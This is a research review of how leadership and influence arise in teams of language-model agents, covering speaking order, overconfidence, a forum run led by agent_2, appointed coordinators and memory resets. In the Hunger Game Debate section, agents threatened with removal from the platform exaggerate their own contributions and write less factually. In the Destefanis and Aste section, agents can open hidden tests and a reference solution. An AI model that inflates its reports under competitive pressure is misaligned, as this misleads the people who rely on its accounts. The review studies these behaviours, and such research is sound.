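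In their debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, Xu and colleagues ran the same questions with the stronger model speaking either first or last. On questions where the two sides' separately collected answers differed, the stronger model won 79.8 percent of the time when it spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.8 percent with the stronger model first and 66.4 percent with it last.

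Speaking order affected influence, but it did not cancel the difference in ability. The strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last and was outnumbered two to one. Speaking last also reduced its influence less when it was far more capable than its teammates.

The 21-point difference may overstate the value of speaking first. A strong agent that speaks last reads messages from two copies of one model, and the second copy has already read the first copy's message. The strong agent therefore often faces a majority as well as an earlier answer. Debates between one strong and one weak agent would remove the majority, but Xu and colleagues used only teams of three.

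Part of the first speaker's advantage seems to come from how readily later speakers give way. When the researchers prompted the strong agent to be less agreeable but still had it speak last, its share of wins rose by 9.6 points, nearly half of what it had lost by going last. When they prompted it to be more agreeable, its share fell by 11.1 points.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their views independently, and the views placed later in the prompt had more influence. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because moving a finished text changes only where it appears to a reader, while changing the speaking order also changes what the later agents write. Both effects could occur on a forum. The post an agent opened most recently is near the end of its context window, which may help agents who post late, while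 an early plan can persist in the posts that respond to it.

The influence gained by speaking first can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates among a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned towards the side that spoke first, mostly in the opening statements and first rounds. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whoever had opened. A twelve-hour run leaves much more time for this effect to wear off, unless the team commits early to something hard to undo, such as a division of the work.

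### Agents that answer before they read

Having agents answer before they read one another's answers limits anchoring only if they then keep their own. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models of seven to nine billion parameters answer each question alone, then again after seeing answers from six simulated peers. The models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6 percent of cases when the peers were split, and in 62.9 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer.

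Models varied widely around the average. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its correct answers, and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent. Six peers in agreement exert much more pressure than one early speaker, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an opening proposal.

Newer models seem much harder to persuade. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents in debates of two or three members ended with their initial answer in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases. These percentages overstate the agents' resistance to persuasion because they include agents that agreed from the start. But in a further experiment, the researchers told one agent to oppose whatever its peer had said. The peer, which ran on Qwen3.8-27B, rated its support for its earlier position at 6.76 before the argument and 5.54 after it, and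 the probability it gave to its chosen answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

Most of Wang and colleagues' forum teams also use Qwen3.8-27B. If the model is as steady there, an early proposal should have little effect on agents that have already formed a view and more on those that have not. The forum is also empty when the teams begin, so many agents have probably started their own experiments before anyone posts a plan. Anchoring may therefore be weaker there than in a debate where agents speak in turn.

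### First to post, first with a plan, first with a success

The agent that opens a debate is both the first to post and the first to propose an answer, so these experiments cannot show which of the two matters. On a forum, different agents can be the first to post, the first to propose a plan and the first to report a success.

If the first post only reports a failed test, other agents have little reason to follow the agent that sent it. If it proposes a plan, several agents may join, and a rival plan then has to be clearly better to be worth the switch. If it reports a success, teammates can check the claim with the judge, so an agent that leads because of that report is benefiting from evidence, even if it found the solution by luck.

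Among Wang and colleagues' agents, agent_2 came to lead although another agent had made the breakthrough. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a multi-day incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in its report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A key coordinator in that incident arrived about ten hours after another agent had founded the agents' message board, though the founder had also designated it as successor. These cases show that an agent can lead without having been first, but two cases are too few to show whether being first improves its chances.

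Researchers could test whether speaking first brings influence by starting one of ten identical copies 15 minutes before the rest, with no other advantage. If being first made no difference, that copy should lead in about one in ten of the teams that have a leader. But very few teams have one. At the rate Wang and colleagues found, collecting 100 teams with leaders would take about 14,000 runs. Recording how many teammates adopt the early agent's first plan would be more practical, because that can happen in any team.

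### Why confident wording is a poor guide

The human studies found that people may take confidence as a sign of competence. Among agents, confident wording is a useful sign of competence only if models sound more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and the evidence suggests that the difference is small.

In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how agents respond to pressure from users, agents also rated their confidence. Most ratings were between 83 and 99, even for incorrect answers. This range was too narrow for the researchers to use the ratings to sort the questions. A teammate who reads "I am 95 percent sure" from such an agent learns very little, because the agent would probably have written something similar about a wrong answer.

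Debates with a single winner make overconfidence easy to detect, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100 percent. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 such debates among ten models and had each side privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 72.9 percent after the opening speeches to 83.3 percent by the end, although each side had by then read the other's arguments. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75 percent or more.

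The models remained overconfident when they debated identical copies of themselves, with their average estimate of their chance of winning rising from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that this chance was exactly 50 percent, the average estimate started at 50.0 and still rose to 57.1. The models gave these estimates privately, so they were not simply bluffing to impress an opponent.

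Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which human college debaters gave themselves a 65 percent chance of winning on average, which is also too high. But the humans' estimates had a standard deviation of 35.1 points, against 7.9 for the models. The debaters expected to win some debates and lose others, while the models were fairly confident nearly every time.

When an agent writes on a forum that a direction is closed, the firm wording may reflect its model's usual style rather than the strength of its evidence. Members of a team of identical copies share that style, so differences in how sure they sound could come from chance, their prompts or what has happened to them during the run.

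### Whether agents follow the more confident peer

Even an unreliable signal can win followers if agents respond to it. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, isolated the effect of wording by having a peer state the same number in neutral, assertive, hedged and longer messages. Eight small models each gave the probability that a statement was true, read the peer's message and gave a new probability. The peer's influence is the share of the distance between them that the model travelled:

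weight = (new probability − old probability) / (peer's probability − old probability)

If a model starts at 40 percent, reads a peer at 80 percent and moves to 60, the weight is 0.5. If it moves to 30 instead, the weight is −0.25, because it has moved away from the peer.

Over 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar found that the weight an agent gave a peer depended on the wording as well as the numbers, and was sometimes negative. Wording can therefore change a peer's influence even when the content stays the same. In simulations of 10,000 agents built from these measurements, the wording and each model's own tendency to drift determined where the population ended up, while who could talk to whom made almost no difference. But a simulation that repeats one kind of exchange thousands of times can magnify a small bias that would matter less among agents with tools to test a claim.

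Qu and colleagues compared peers that committed to an answer with peers that didn't. When all six peers wrote that they were unsure, the models changed their answers in 25.3 percent of cases. When three peers committed to the right answer and three to wrong ones, the models changed their answers in 34.9 percent. Most of this increase came from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer slightly less often than it did with unsure peers. An unsure peer also offers no answer to adopt, so the comparison doesn't isolate confidence. Comparing peers that write "probably B" with peers that write "certainly B" would isolate it better.

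The headline finding of *Herd Behavior* (2025) is that agents switch answers more often when their own confidence is low and the peer's "perceived confidence" is high. In the main experiment, perceived confidence is the probability that the agent itself would have given the peer's answer, which has nothing to do with how sure the peer sounds. The agents are therefore sensibly switching to answers they already considered plausible.

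The clearest results from real debates are mixed. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes two models that debate questions about cause and effect and attach a confidence score to their answers. Both were more often persuaded by arguments with high scores, though the paper does not establish whether the scores themselves or better arguments persuaded them. In 577 cases, however, the debate corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90 percent confident in a wrong answer.

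Confidence might also bring influence by making an agent less likely to change its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models with lower initial confidence were more likely to change their minds over several rounds of persuasion. If one agent keeps its answer while its teammates gradually give up theirs, the team ends with that agent's answer, even if its wording impressed nobody. The effect of low agreeableness in Xu and colleagues' debates fits this explanation. Researchers could separate persistence from persuasive wording by having one agent defend its answer in hedged language and another in confident language, with neither changing its answer.

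Forceful argument can also mislead an agent acting as a judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one agent give a true answer and another vigorously defend a false one, then asked the same model to choose between them. Even small models could persuade the judge to choose the false answer, often with high confidence. The agent defending the false answer used arguments as well as a forceful tone, so this is evidence about persuasion in general more than about sounding confident.

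### Boasting when only one agent can win

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents have a reason to make themselves look good. They told the agents that the debate was a contest with only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In each round, all the agents read the earlier rounds and then wrote their proposals at the same time. The groups of four consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.

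A language model rated the proposals for puffery (exaggerated claims about one's own contribution), aggression, alarmist language and flattery. The over-competition score in the table combines these ratings. BrowseComp-Plus consists of search questions with known answers. The other two tasks are open-ended, so the researchers measured factuality, the average rating of an answer's claims when checked against search results.

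| Groups of four agents | Ordinary debate | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

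The contest made agents boast more and write less accurately, especially on the open-ended tasks, where nobody could prove a boast wrong. A fair judge, which scored each proposal after every round on criteria such as correctness and clarity, reduced the boasting and recovered part of the lost factuality. But accuracy on the search questions fell by half with the judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

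The study doesn't measure whether boasters gain followers. In one variant, the agents voted on which proposal was worst, and the outcome roughly matched the models' ranks on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents judged mainly by quality. But in the groups of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the most competitive model and the top of the leaderboard, so we can't tell from the votes whether it did well because of its answers or its boasts.

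Wang and colleagues did not set up a contest in which the loser is removed, and they asked their agents to report failures as well as successes. Their agents' posts are therefore likely to contain less boasting than proposals from agents that expect such a contest.

### If stated confidence were accurate

Agents may be right to follow confident teammates if that confidence is calibrated, because they would then be following competence. An agent is calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true.

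Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, show mathematically when weighting answers by confidence improves a debate. In their model, identical agents count the answers they have seen and lean towards the common ones. Without confidence scores, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. It rises if agents weight each answer by its author's confidence and more confident answers are more often right.

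A small example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose two agents give the right answer and three agree on a wrong one. A plain count gives the right answer 40 percent of the weight. If votes are weighted by stated confidence, and the two correct agents state 8 out of 10 while the others state 4, the right answer's share rises to 16/28, or 57 percent. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 8/32, or 25 percent. If everyone states 9, as overconfident models tend to do, it stays at 40 percent.

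Zhu and colleagues then trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. Debates with the trained models were 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary debates on six benchmarks. Much of this gain only recovered accuracy lost in ordinary debate, which often did worse than a vote without discussion. The trained models gained at most 2 points over such a vote on the four benchmarks used in training, and between 1.5 and 6 points on the other two.

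Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrected models' confidence scores without changing the models themselves. GPT-4o-mini debated either Phi-4 or Llama-3.1-70B on four benchmarks. The confidence scores came either from the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer or from a number it reported. In the calibrated conditions below, the researchers used Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each raw score into an estimated chance of being right. The last column averages all eight combinations of partner and benchmark.

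| Confidence shown in the debate | MMLU with Phi-4 (percent correct) | MATH with Llama (percent correct) | Average of eight (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| Word probability, raw | 80.1 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Word probability, calibrated | 83.5 | 71.1 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported, raw | 82.9 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| Self-reported, calibrated | 83.4 | 72.5 | 76.3 |

Calibrated scores did best on average, which supports the reply. But raw self-reported scores already gave about two thirds of the improvement, and calibration made the results slightly worse on MATH with Llama. Part of the gain also comes from how Lin and Hooi chose the final answer when the two agents still disagreed at the end. They used the more confident agent's answer, but in debates without scores they chose at random. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the individual agents' final answers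 improved too.

The MMLU debates with Phi-4 show that raw confidence can mislead. At the start, when exactly one agent was right and their raw word-probability scores differed, the correct agent was more confident in 61 percent of cases. After one round of debate, it was more confident in only 27 of 99 such disagreements, so following the more confident agent would have been much worse than tossing a coin. With calibrated scores, the figure after one round was 57 percent, which is better than chance but still not a reliable way to identify the correct agent.

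The agents in these debates also had help using the scores. The prompt told them to pay special attention to one another's confidence, and Zhu and colleagues had to train their models to do so. Forum agents get no such help, and nobody has corrected the certainty in their posts against a record of past claims. Such a record could be kept for claims that the judge can settle, such as a prediction that a change will raise the score. But an agent that proposes a plan for the next three hours has usually made too few such proposals for its teammates to know how far to trust its certainty.

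## Leading by organising the work

Agents rarely direct their teammates throughout a run. Wang and colleagues searched 707 forum runs and found 149 with eight or more instructions addressed to a named teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions for the whole run in only five of those 149, all involving small teams working on the groundwater task. Typically, the agent that gave the most instructions gave about a third of them.

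A third is weak evidence of leadership, because in a run with few instructions the busiest agent can easily reach that share by luck.

### How much luck can explain

Suppose a team of five gives eight instructions, and each agent is equally likely to give each one. An even split would be 20 percent per agent, but random splits are rarely even. On average, the busiest agent would give 3.2 of the eight, or 40 percent. In a team of ten giving eight instructions, the busiest agent would give about 30 percent. The typical share of a third falls between these chance baselines, so it is roughly what agents equally likely to give instructions would produce.

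The baseline drops as the number of instructions grows. With 56 instructions, the busiest of five equal agents would give about 15, or 27 percent, so a share of a third would begin to suggest more than chance. Wang and colleagues don't report how many instructions a typical run had or compare the shares with a baseline.

One agent can give a majority of the instructions by luck. With eight instructions, this would happen in 5 percent of teams of five and 26 percent of teams of three. If all 149 runs had been teams of five with eight instructions, luck would have produced about eight apparent leaders, more than the five that Wang and colleagues found. A lucky majority is rarer in larger teams and with more instructions, and the researchers counted only agents that gave most of the instructions for the whole run. Still, finding five such agents isn't enough by itself to show that leaders emerge.

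The one run with a leader that they read in full is harder to put down to luck. In this team of five, agent_2 gave 31 of the 56 instructions. An even share would have been 11.2, and the standard deviation for one agent's count would be:

√(56 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3

Agent_2's count was more than six standard deviations above an even share, but that figure overstates the evidence because instructions aren't independent of one another. In one post, agent_2 gave steps to four teammates. If every instruction had come in a batch of four, luck would produce an imbalance this large in about one run in 80. Wang and colleagues also picked this run because one agent dominated it, and the most lopsided of 149 runs is bound to look striking. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because several of the posts they quote contain instructions for only one teammate. The other agents' responses to the instructions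 are stronger evidence.

### Why the leaders appeared on one task

Duplicate answers waste turns at the judge on the groundwater task. In most teams, members tried to prevent them without a leader by announcing which numbers they were about to try. This habit developed in 86 percent of the groundwater teams, 40 percent of the teams on one of the graphics-chip tasks and at most 20 percent on any other task. Once one agent in a groundwater team began announcing its numbers, 88 percent of its teammates did the same.

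Reservations didn't work perfectly. In two runs where Wang and colleagues could match each reservation with the judge's log, agents reserved a new answer and tried it within two minutes in 43 percent of cases. In about a third, they reserved an answer that a teammate had tried a few minutes earlier. An agent that kept track of what everyone had tried could have saved many of those turns.

This may explain why the leaders appeared in the groundwater task. But the study includes about 100 groundwater runs, so even on this task only about one team in 20 had a leader.

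### How agent_2 took charge

Agent_4 made the team's breakthrough after 1.42 hours, when it reported a score of 56.7 from a new region of the search. Eight minutes later, agent_2 posted a plan for exploring that region. It thanked agent_4, listed the settings that everyone should keep fixed, divided up the remaining directions and took some itself. It also corrected a value that agent_1 was about to use.

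Within another five minutes, agent_2 was making rules for the whole team. It warned that raising one of the position values had cut the score to 5.7 and told everyone not to change it.

Agent_0 expected a low score from changing a value, while agent_1 thought the change was worth trying. Agent_2 said it would run one test itself and specified which result would prove agent_0 right and end agent_1's work in that direction. About seven minutes later, it reported a score of 10.4 and declared the direction closed for everyone. Saying in advance what a result would mean leaves less to argue about afterwards, but a single test is weak evidence for closing a direction to five agents. Wang and colleagues don't report whether that direction held better answers.

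By the third hour, the best answers lay along a path on which the score rose a little with each step. Agent_2 posted a queue of the next steps and assigned each one to a named teammate. When a result made this queue out of date a few minutes later, Agent_2 posted a new one.

After 4.84 hours, agent_2 complained that agent_4 had just wasted a turn by submitting the same answer as agent_2. It reserved the main line of search for itself and told agent_4 to hold. Fifty minutes later, agent_2 took over the step that agent_4 had been waiting to try and told it to stand by. Agent_2 stopped posting coordinating messages about an hour later.

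### Whether the others complied

The other agents cited agent_2's posts as their plan and accepted the steps it gave them. When a result contradicted agent_1's theory of how one value should change, agent_1 withdrew the theory and wrote that agent_2's approach had been right.

The logs show that the agents did what they posted. In one case, agent_2 assigned a step to agent_3, which opened the post less than two minutes later. Agent_3 announced that it was trying the step, and the judge logged the submission about two and a half minutes after that. For every relay result that a teammate reported, Wang and colleagues found a real submission made 0.8 to 2.2 minutes before the post.

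These submissions don't fully show that agent_2 changed what its teammates did. Once the team had found the ridge, agent_3 might have tried the next point on it without being told to. The order to hold is better evidence, because an agent that wants a higher score has no obvious reason to stop submitting. Agent_4 had been making 9.1 submissions per 20 minutes, close to the limit of ten. After it opened the order, its rate fell to 4.0 and later recovered to 8.3. Agent_4 posted that it was resubmitting each new best answer during the hold, which may explain some of the submissions it still made.

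### What the team gained and lost

At those rates, the order reduced agent_4's submissions by about 13 over the fifty minutes, which is about a tenth of the 125 that the whole team could make at most in that time. Some of the missing submissions might have duplicated agent_2's, in which case the team lost less.

The team's best score rose 7.6 points, from 60.3 to 67.9, in the five hours or so between agent_2 taking charge and its last post. It rose another 5.2 points, to 73.05, in the roughly five hours that remained. Early gains are usually easier, so the smaller second gain doesn't suggest that the team needed agent_2 to make progress.

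The run finished fourth of the ten five-agent runs. If having a leader made no difference, a team would still finish fourth or better 40 percent of the time. If lone agents' scores on this task followed a bell curve, the best of five agents that never communicated would score about 71. The team with a leader scored only slightly higher. One run can't establish whether agent_2 helped, but this result gives no reason to credit agent_2 with much organising skill.

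### What made the others follow agent_2

Because agent_4 had made the discovery, Wang and colleagues conclude that agent_2's authority came from organising the search. The order of events supports this conclusion but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

We can't tell from this case whether agent_2 led through talk or competence, because the paper doesn't report how many posts each agent wrote or how each scored individually. Agent_2 wrote at most 192 of the run's 494 posts, or 39 percent, since other agents wrote the 302 posts that named it. An equal share would have been about 99 posts, so agent_2 may have posted less than the average member or almost twice as much.

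Agent_2's rank by score is just as uncertain. By the time it took charge, the team's best score had risen from agent_4's 56.7 to 60.3, and the paper doesn't identify which agent's answer scored 60.3. Even if it was agent_2's, the agents are identical copies, so a high score would show success during the run, not greater ability.

Speaking first and sounding confident could also explain why teammates followed agent_2. It posted a plan for the new region within minutes of the breakthrough and wrote in firm terms, calling one result a "catastrophe" and ruling out directions for the whole team. Its teammates also had some evidence that its plans were good, since a test result had supported it when agent_1 disagreed. Agent_1's retraction suggests that this evidence mattered to at least one follower.

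### Appointed managers

Teams did worse when Wang and colleagues appointed an orchestrator to organise their work. On all three tasks with reported results, these managed teams scored below both forum teams and independent agents, whatever the number of teams. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams (100 agents in all) scored 68.4. The average forum team scored 76.5, and the best of ten agents working alone would be expected to score 79.9.

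This comparison doesn't test emergent leaders, because it changed several things besides adding a manager. The workers had no forum and had to wait for assignments, so they were idle whenever the manager was slow, whereas agent_2's teammates were free to ignore it. The manager's own solutions didn't count. The manager also had its position before it had done anything, while agent_2 first posted a plan that the others found worth following.

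In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) ran a cleaner test in which agents with a manager could still talk to each other. Teams of two, four or eight copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs in a shared workspace. In some teams, the researchers told one agent it was the coordinator but didn't tell the others.

Naming a coordinator had almost no effect. No agent became a hub for messages, with or without one. In teams of eight, none of the 1,170 channels on one task and only two of the 1,077 on the other carried an unusually large share of an agent's messages.

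The coordinator didn't reliably help even when two agents had received contradictory rules and someone had to settle the conflict. Teams of four that could use files freely succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with a coordinator and 12 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one set of eight-agent runs, teams with a coordinator did clearly worse, but the agents could open the hidden tests and the reference solution. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment without that access.

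These results suggest that giving one agent a title in its prompt isn't enough to make it a leader. They are less informative about emergent leaders, because the analysis tracks who messaged whom, not what the messages contained. An agent could direct a team with a few well-chosen messages, or by addressing everyone at once, without becoming a hub.

In the eight-agent teams on a task with a four-part specification, the four agents that held no part of the specification sent 62 percent of the messages, since they had to ask the others for everything. None of these agents became a hub. This is only weak evidence against the babble hypothesis, because they may have been asking questions rather than proposing plans.

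Destefanis and Aste also describe a failure that a good organiser might have prevented. Their teams had to build an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. With eight agents, each responsible for a single step, all ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end, though they discussed it in every run. The answer was in the specification, but the relevant instructions were split between two agents. No agent decided how to settle the question and then announced the result to everyone, as agent_2 had done in the dispute over the position value.

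An appointed coordinator may lack this skill too. In *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a copy of the team's own model read the members' answers each round, wrote advice to each member and decided whether to continue. When the answers agreed, it stopped after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 rounds. Agreement is a poor reason to stop if the agents share a mistake, and a copy of the same model may struggle to notice it.

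A simple rule about who goes next can do part of a leader's work, much as reservations did in the groundwater teams. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 runs with eight models, compared several ways of coordinating a team. Agents that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 44 percent better than agents left entirely to themselves. In teams of 16 at one level of difficulty, they also did 14 percent better than teams with central coordination.

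### How identical copies come to play different roles

Agent_2 and its teammates were copies of one model with the same instructions, so something during the run must have made one of them the planner. An agent's number can be enough to single it out. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), copies of one model each hold part of the data and must combine it. When 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had to find the largest number in the data, nearly all of them sent their information to Agent 0 without being told to. As copies of the same model, they may have all reasoned that the first agent on the list was the natural choice.

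Agent 0 collected information rather than giving instructions, so it was a leader only in a loose sense. This suited a simple task, but on the hardest tasks, such as sorting data spread across the whole team, the paper reports that teams did worse when a central agent emerged. It attributes this to the amount of data that agent had to process. Central agents weren't assigned at random, however, so teams that formed one may have differed in other ways. The agent's number can't explain why agent_2 took charge in the groundwater run, since an agent_0 was available.

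Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied how copies of a model come to differ when they can't communicate. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 175, ten guesses of 17 add up to 170 and ten guesses of 18 add up to 180, so the agents can hit the target only if some of them guess differently from the rest. Agents that all follow the same rule can go back and forth between too low and too high without ever succeeding.

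Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, all ten agents had identical prompts. In the second, each agent also received a persona, a short description of a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, Riedl gave the agents personas and also asked them to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing.

Agents given identical prompts still came to differ, but Riedl attributes this to random variation in their answers and gradual drift. When agents had personas, some consistently guessed higher or lower than others, and asking them to think about the other agents made these roles more distinct. Experiments with three other large models gave similar results. The share of groups with clear differences between agents ranged from 64 to 89 percent with identical prompts, and from 86 to 97 percent when agents had personas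 and were asked to think about the others.

The particular personas a group received made no detectable difference to its performance. Riedl concludes that the agents mainly need a marker that sets each one apart, and that thinking about one another then turns small differences into stable roles. But success rates with GPT-4.1 didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so stable roles didn't clearly make the groups better at the task. The third prompt also explicitly mentioned roles, so their emergence was less spontaneous than it may sound.

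The forum teams had no personas, but their members had numbers, different histories and a record of who had posted what. Chance could have led one of them into a role through the process Riedl describes. For example, agent_2 might have checked the forum just after agent_4's success and posted a plan before anyone else. If two teammates cited the plan and agent_2 read their replies, its context window would then have contained evidence that it was the planner. It might have posted another plan, giving its teammates one more reason to wait for the next. Riedl's agents never exchanged messages or had a leader, so applying the result to agent_2 is a conjecture.

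Teammates might welcome such a role because an agent that reads "take step 4" doesn't have to work out what four teammates are about to do. Agents running on a Qwen3 model often got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others would guess, and Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. If avoiding such reasoning is part of the appeal, agents should follow instructions more readily when their choices can collide, as in the groundwater task.

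To test whether agent_2 became leader by chance, researchers could save the state of all five agents at the moment of agent_4's breakthrough and restart the run from there many times. If agent_2 took charge in most of the restarts, the cause would be something that had already happened by that moment. If the leader varied between restarts, or usually no leader emerged, agent_2 probably became leader by chance in the minutes after the breakthrough.

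## Whether leadership survives context resets and memory loss

Agent_2's teammates followed it for about five hours, and Wang and colleagues mention no context resets in their account of that run. Some projects last for days or weeks, long enough for an agent to fill its context window many times. Each time, the software resets the context, clearing or summarising the text the agent relies on to know who has been leading. A leader can then lose its position even without a rival, because it forgets that it was coordinating or its followers forget that they agreed to wait for its plans.

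### What happens when a context window fills

Developers differ in whether they let the agent itself decide what to keep.

In the AI Village, each agent decides what to write in its memory file. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) includes the explanation that the agents received. After up to about 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to consolidate, which means adding a note to its memory file and starting a new session. According to Kozobarich, the agent then sees who it is, what the Village is, its tools, the current goal, the recent chat, its memory file and a little of what it last did on its computer. If the file grows too long, the software prompts the agent to shorten it. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* explains that the file also carries over when humans set a new goal.

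*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) saves memories with a separate background program. When a session ends or the context window is nearly full, this program divides the log into episodes, such as an attempt to query a database. It then stores the information it rates most useful for future tasks in a searchable form.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents look for food and eventually die, gives them much less memory. At every step, each agent writes itself a short note to read at the next. It loses anything it leaves out, unless it or another agent has written the information down somewhere in the world.

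A leader's role is more likely to disappear from followers' notes if they rewrite those notes than if they only add to them. Suppose a follower rewrites all its notes at every reset and keeps the line "agent_2 assigns the steps" nine times out of ten. The line then has a 43 percent chance of surviving eight resets and a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty. If the follower only adds to its notes, the line stays until the file gets too long. Village agents usually add, and AI Digest told them that rewrites were uncommon. In TerraLingua, agents write their notes afresh at every step, so a line with a 99 percent chance of being kept each time would have only a 13 percent chance of surviving 200 steps.

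### What the notes leave out

*When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026), an engineering study of memory shared between agents, describes three problems that could affect leaders. A decision from one conversation may be missing from the next context window, so a follower may not know the team agreed to a plan. An old summary may survive after the decision has changed, so a follower may keep taking orders from an agent that has stepped down. An agent may mistake repetition for new evidence. If three agents copy "agent_2 is coordinating" from the same post, a restarted teammate that reads their notes may count them as three separate confirmations.

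Kozobarich observed a related problem in the Village. After several summaries, an agent's conclusion often survives without the reasoning and doubts that went with it. A follower might begin with "agent_2's last two plans raised the score, but the third is untested" and end with "agent_2's plans are reliable", with no record of how little evidence it had. A leader could therefore keep its position after its plans stopped working, whether it had earned its reputation through good results or frequent posts.

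An agent may not act on a commitment even if it is still in its notes. During the Village's day of work on memory, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent a teammate the same feedback twice, although its memory file contained a rule meant to prevent this. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded by writing a script that blocked a message until the sender had filled in four fields. A follower that promised to wait for the leader's plan could likewise read that promise in its notes after a restart and start its own experiment anyway.

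That day, AI Digest reports, Claude Opus 4.5 cut its notes from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its own from 18,000 to 823. Both moved the details to outside files and kept a short reminder to open them. A follower that stores its notes this way and forgets who is leading can find out only by opening the right file.

None of these accounts measures how often summaries lose roles or promises. They are general warnings, an outside observer's impressions, and agents' explanations of their own mistakes, which may be wrong. Researchers could measure the loss by putting ten facts about the task and ten about the team into an agent's context window, letting the agent restart several times, and counting how many of each it can still state and act on.

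Facts about the team may be lost more easily than facts about the task, because a summariser that selects information useful to the task will probably keep a test result over a promise. But an agent can also choose to keep facts about the team. When an appointed leader in the Village rewrote its memory file, its list of facts not to lose included every teammate's name and contributions, according to AI Digest.

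### Four places to store a leader's position

A leader's position can survive a reset only if something outside the cleared context window preserves it. There are four candidates.

The leader's notes can record that it is coordinating and what it planned to assign next. If its position depends on these notes, the other agents follow whoever gives clear instructions, and it leads because it is the one that remembers to give them.

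Followers' notes can record that a certain agent assigns the work. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations, stores this kind of information separately from each agent's event log and diary, as labels for every other agent that cover alliances, conflicts and level of trust. The designers added the labels so that agents wouldn't have to work out their relationships again from raw memories after a gap. The labels would also let a researcher delete one agent's trust in the leader without changing the rest of its memory.

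The shared record includes plans, rules and lists of who owns which task. Agent_2's teammates cited its posts by number as their plan, and a restarted agent could have opened those posts again.

Finally, leadership may survive a reset because of the model's own disposition. A model that tends to take charge whenever it joins a team needs no memory of having led. Identical copies share this tendency, so only a fixed feature of the set-up, such as being number 0 in *Silo-Bench*, could single one out, and the software restores that feature after every restart. Emergence World also restates each agent's assigned role in its prompt, but a leader that depends on that role is appointed rather than emergent.

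The table shows what should happen if the leader's position is stored in only one place. A reset here means clearing an agent's context window and deleting its notes.

| Where the position is stored | Only the leader is reset | Only the followers are reset | Only the shared record is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's notes | It stops giving instructions | It keeps giving instructions, and the others still follow them | It posts the plan again |
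| The followers' notes | They ask it what to do next, and it may resume | They give its instructions no more weight than anyone else's | They keep following it |
| The shared record | It reads the plan and resumes, or another agent takes over the plan | They read the plan and keep following it | They stop following once the plan has left their context windows |
| The model's disposition | It takes charge again after a delay | It wins them over again | It keeps leading |

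A leader's position probably depends on records in several places, and one record can be used to restore another. If followers forget the leader but the forum still holds the leader's plans, they may read the posts and write the same notes again. Researchers would therefore have to reset the followers both with and without the old posts. Erasing the posts also has a delayed effect, because agents that have already read the plan keep it in their context windows until the next reset.

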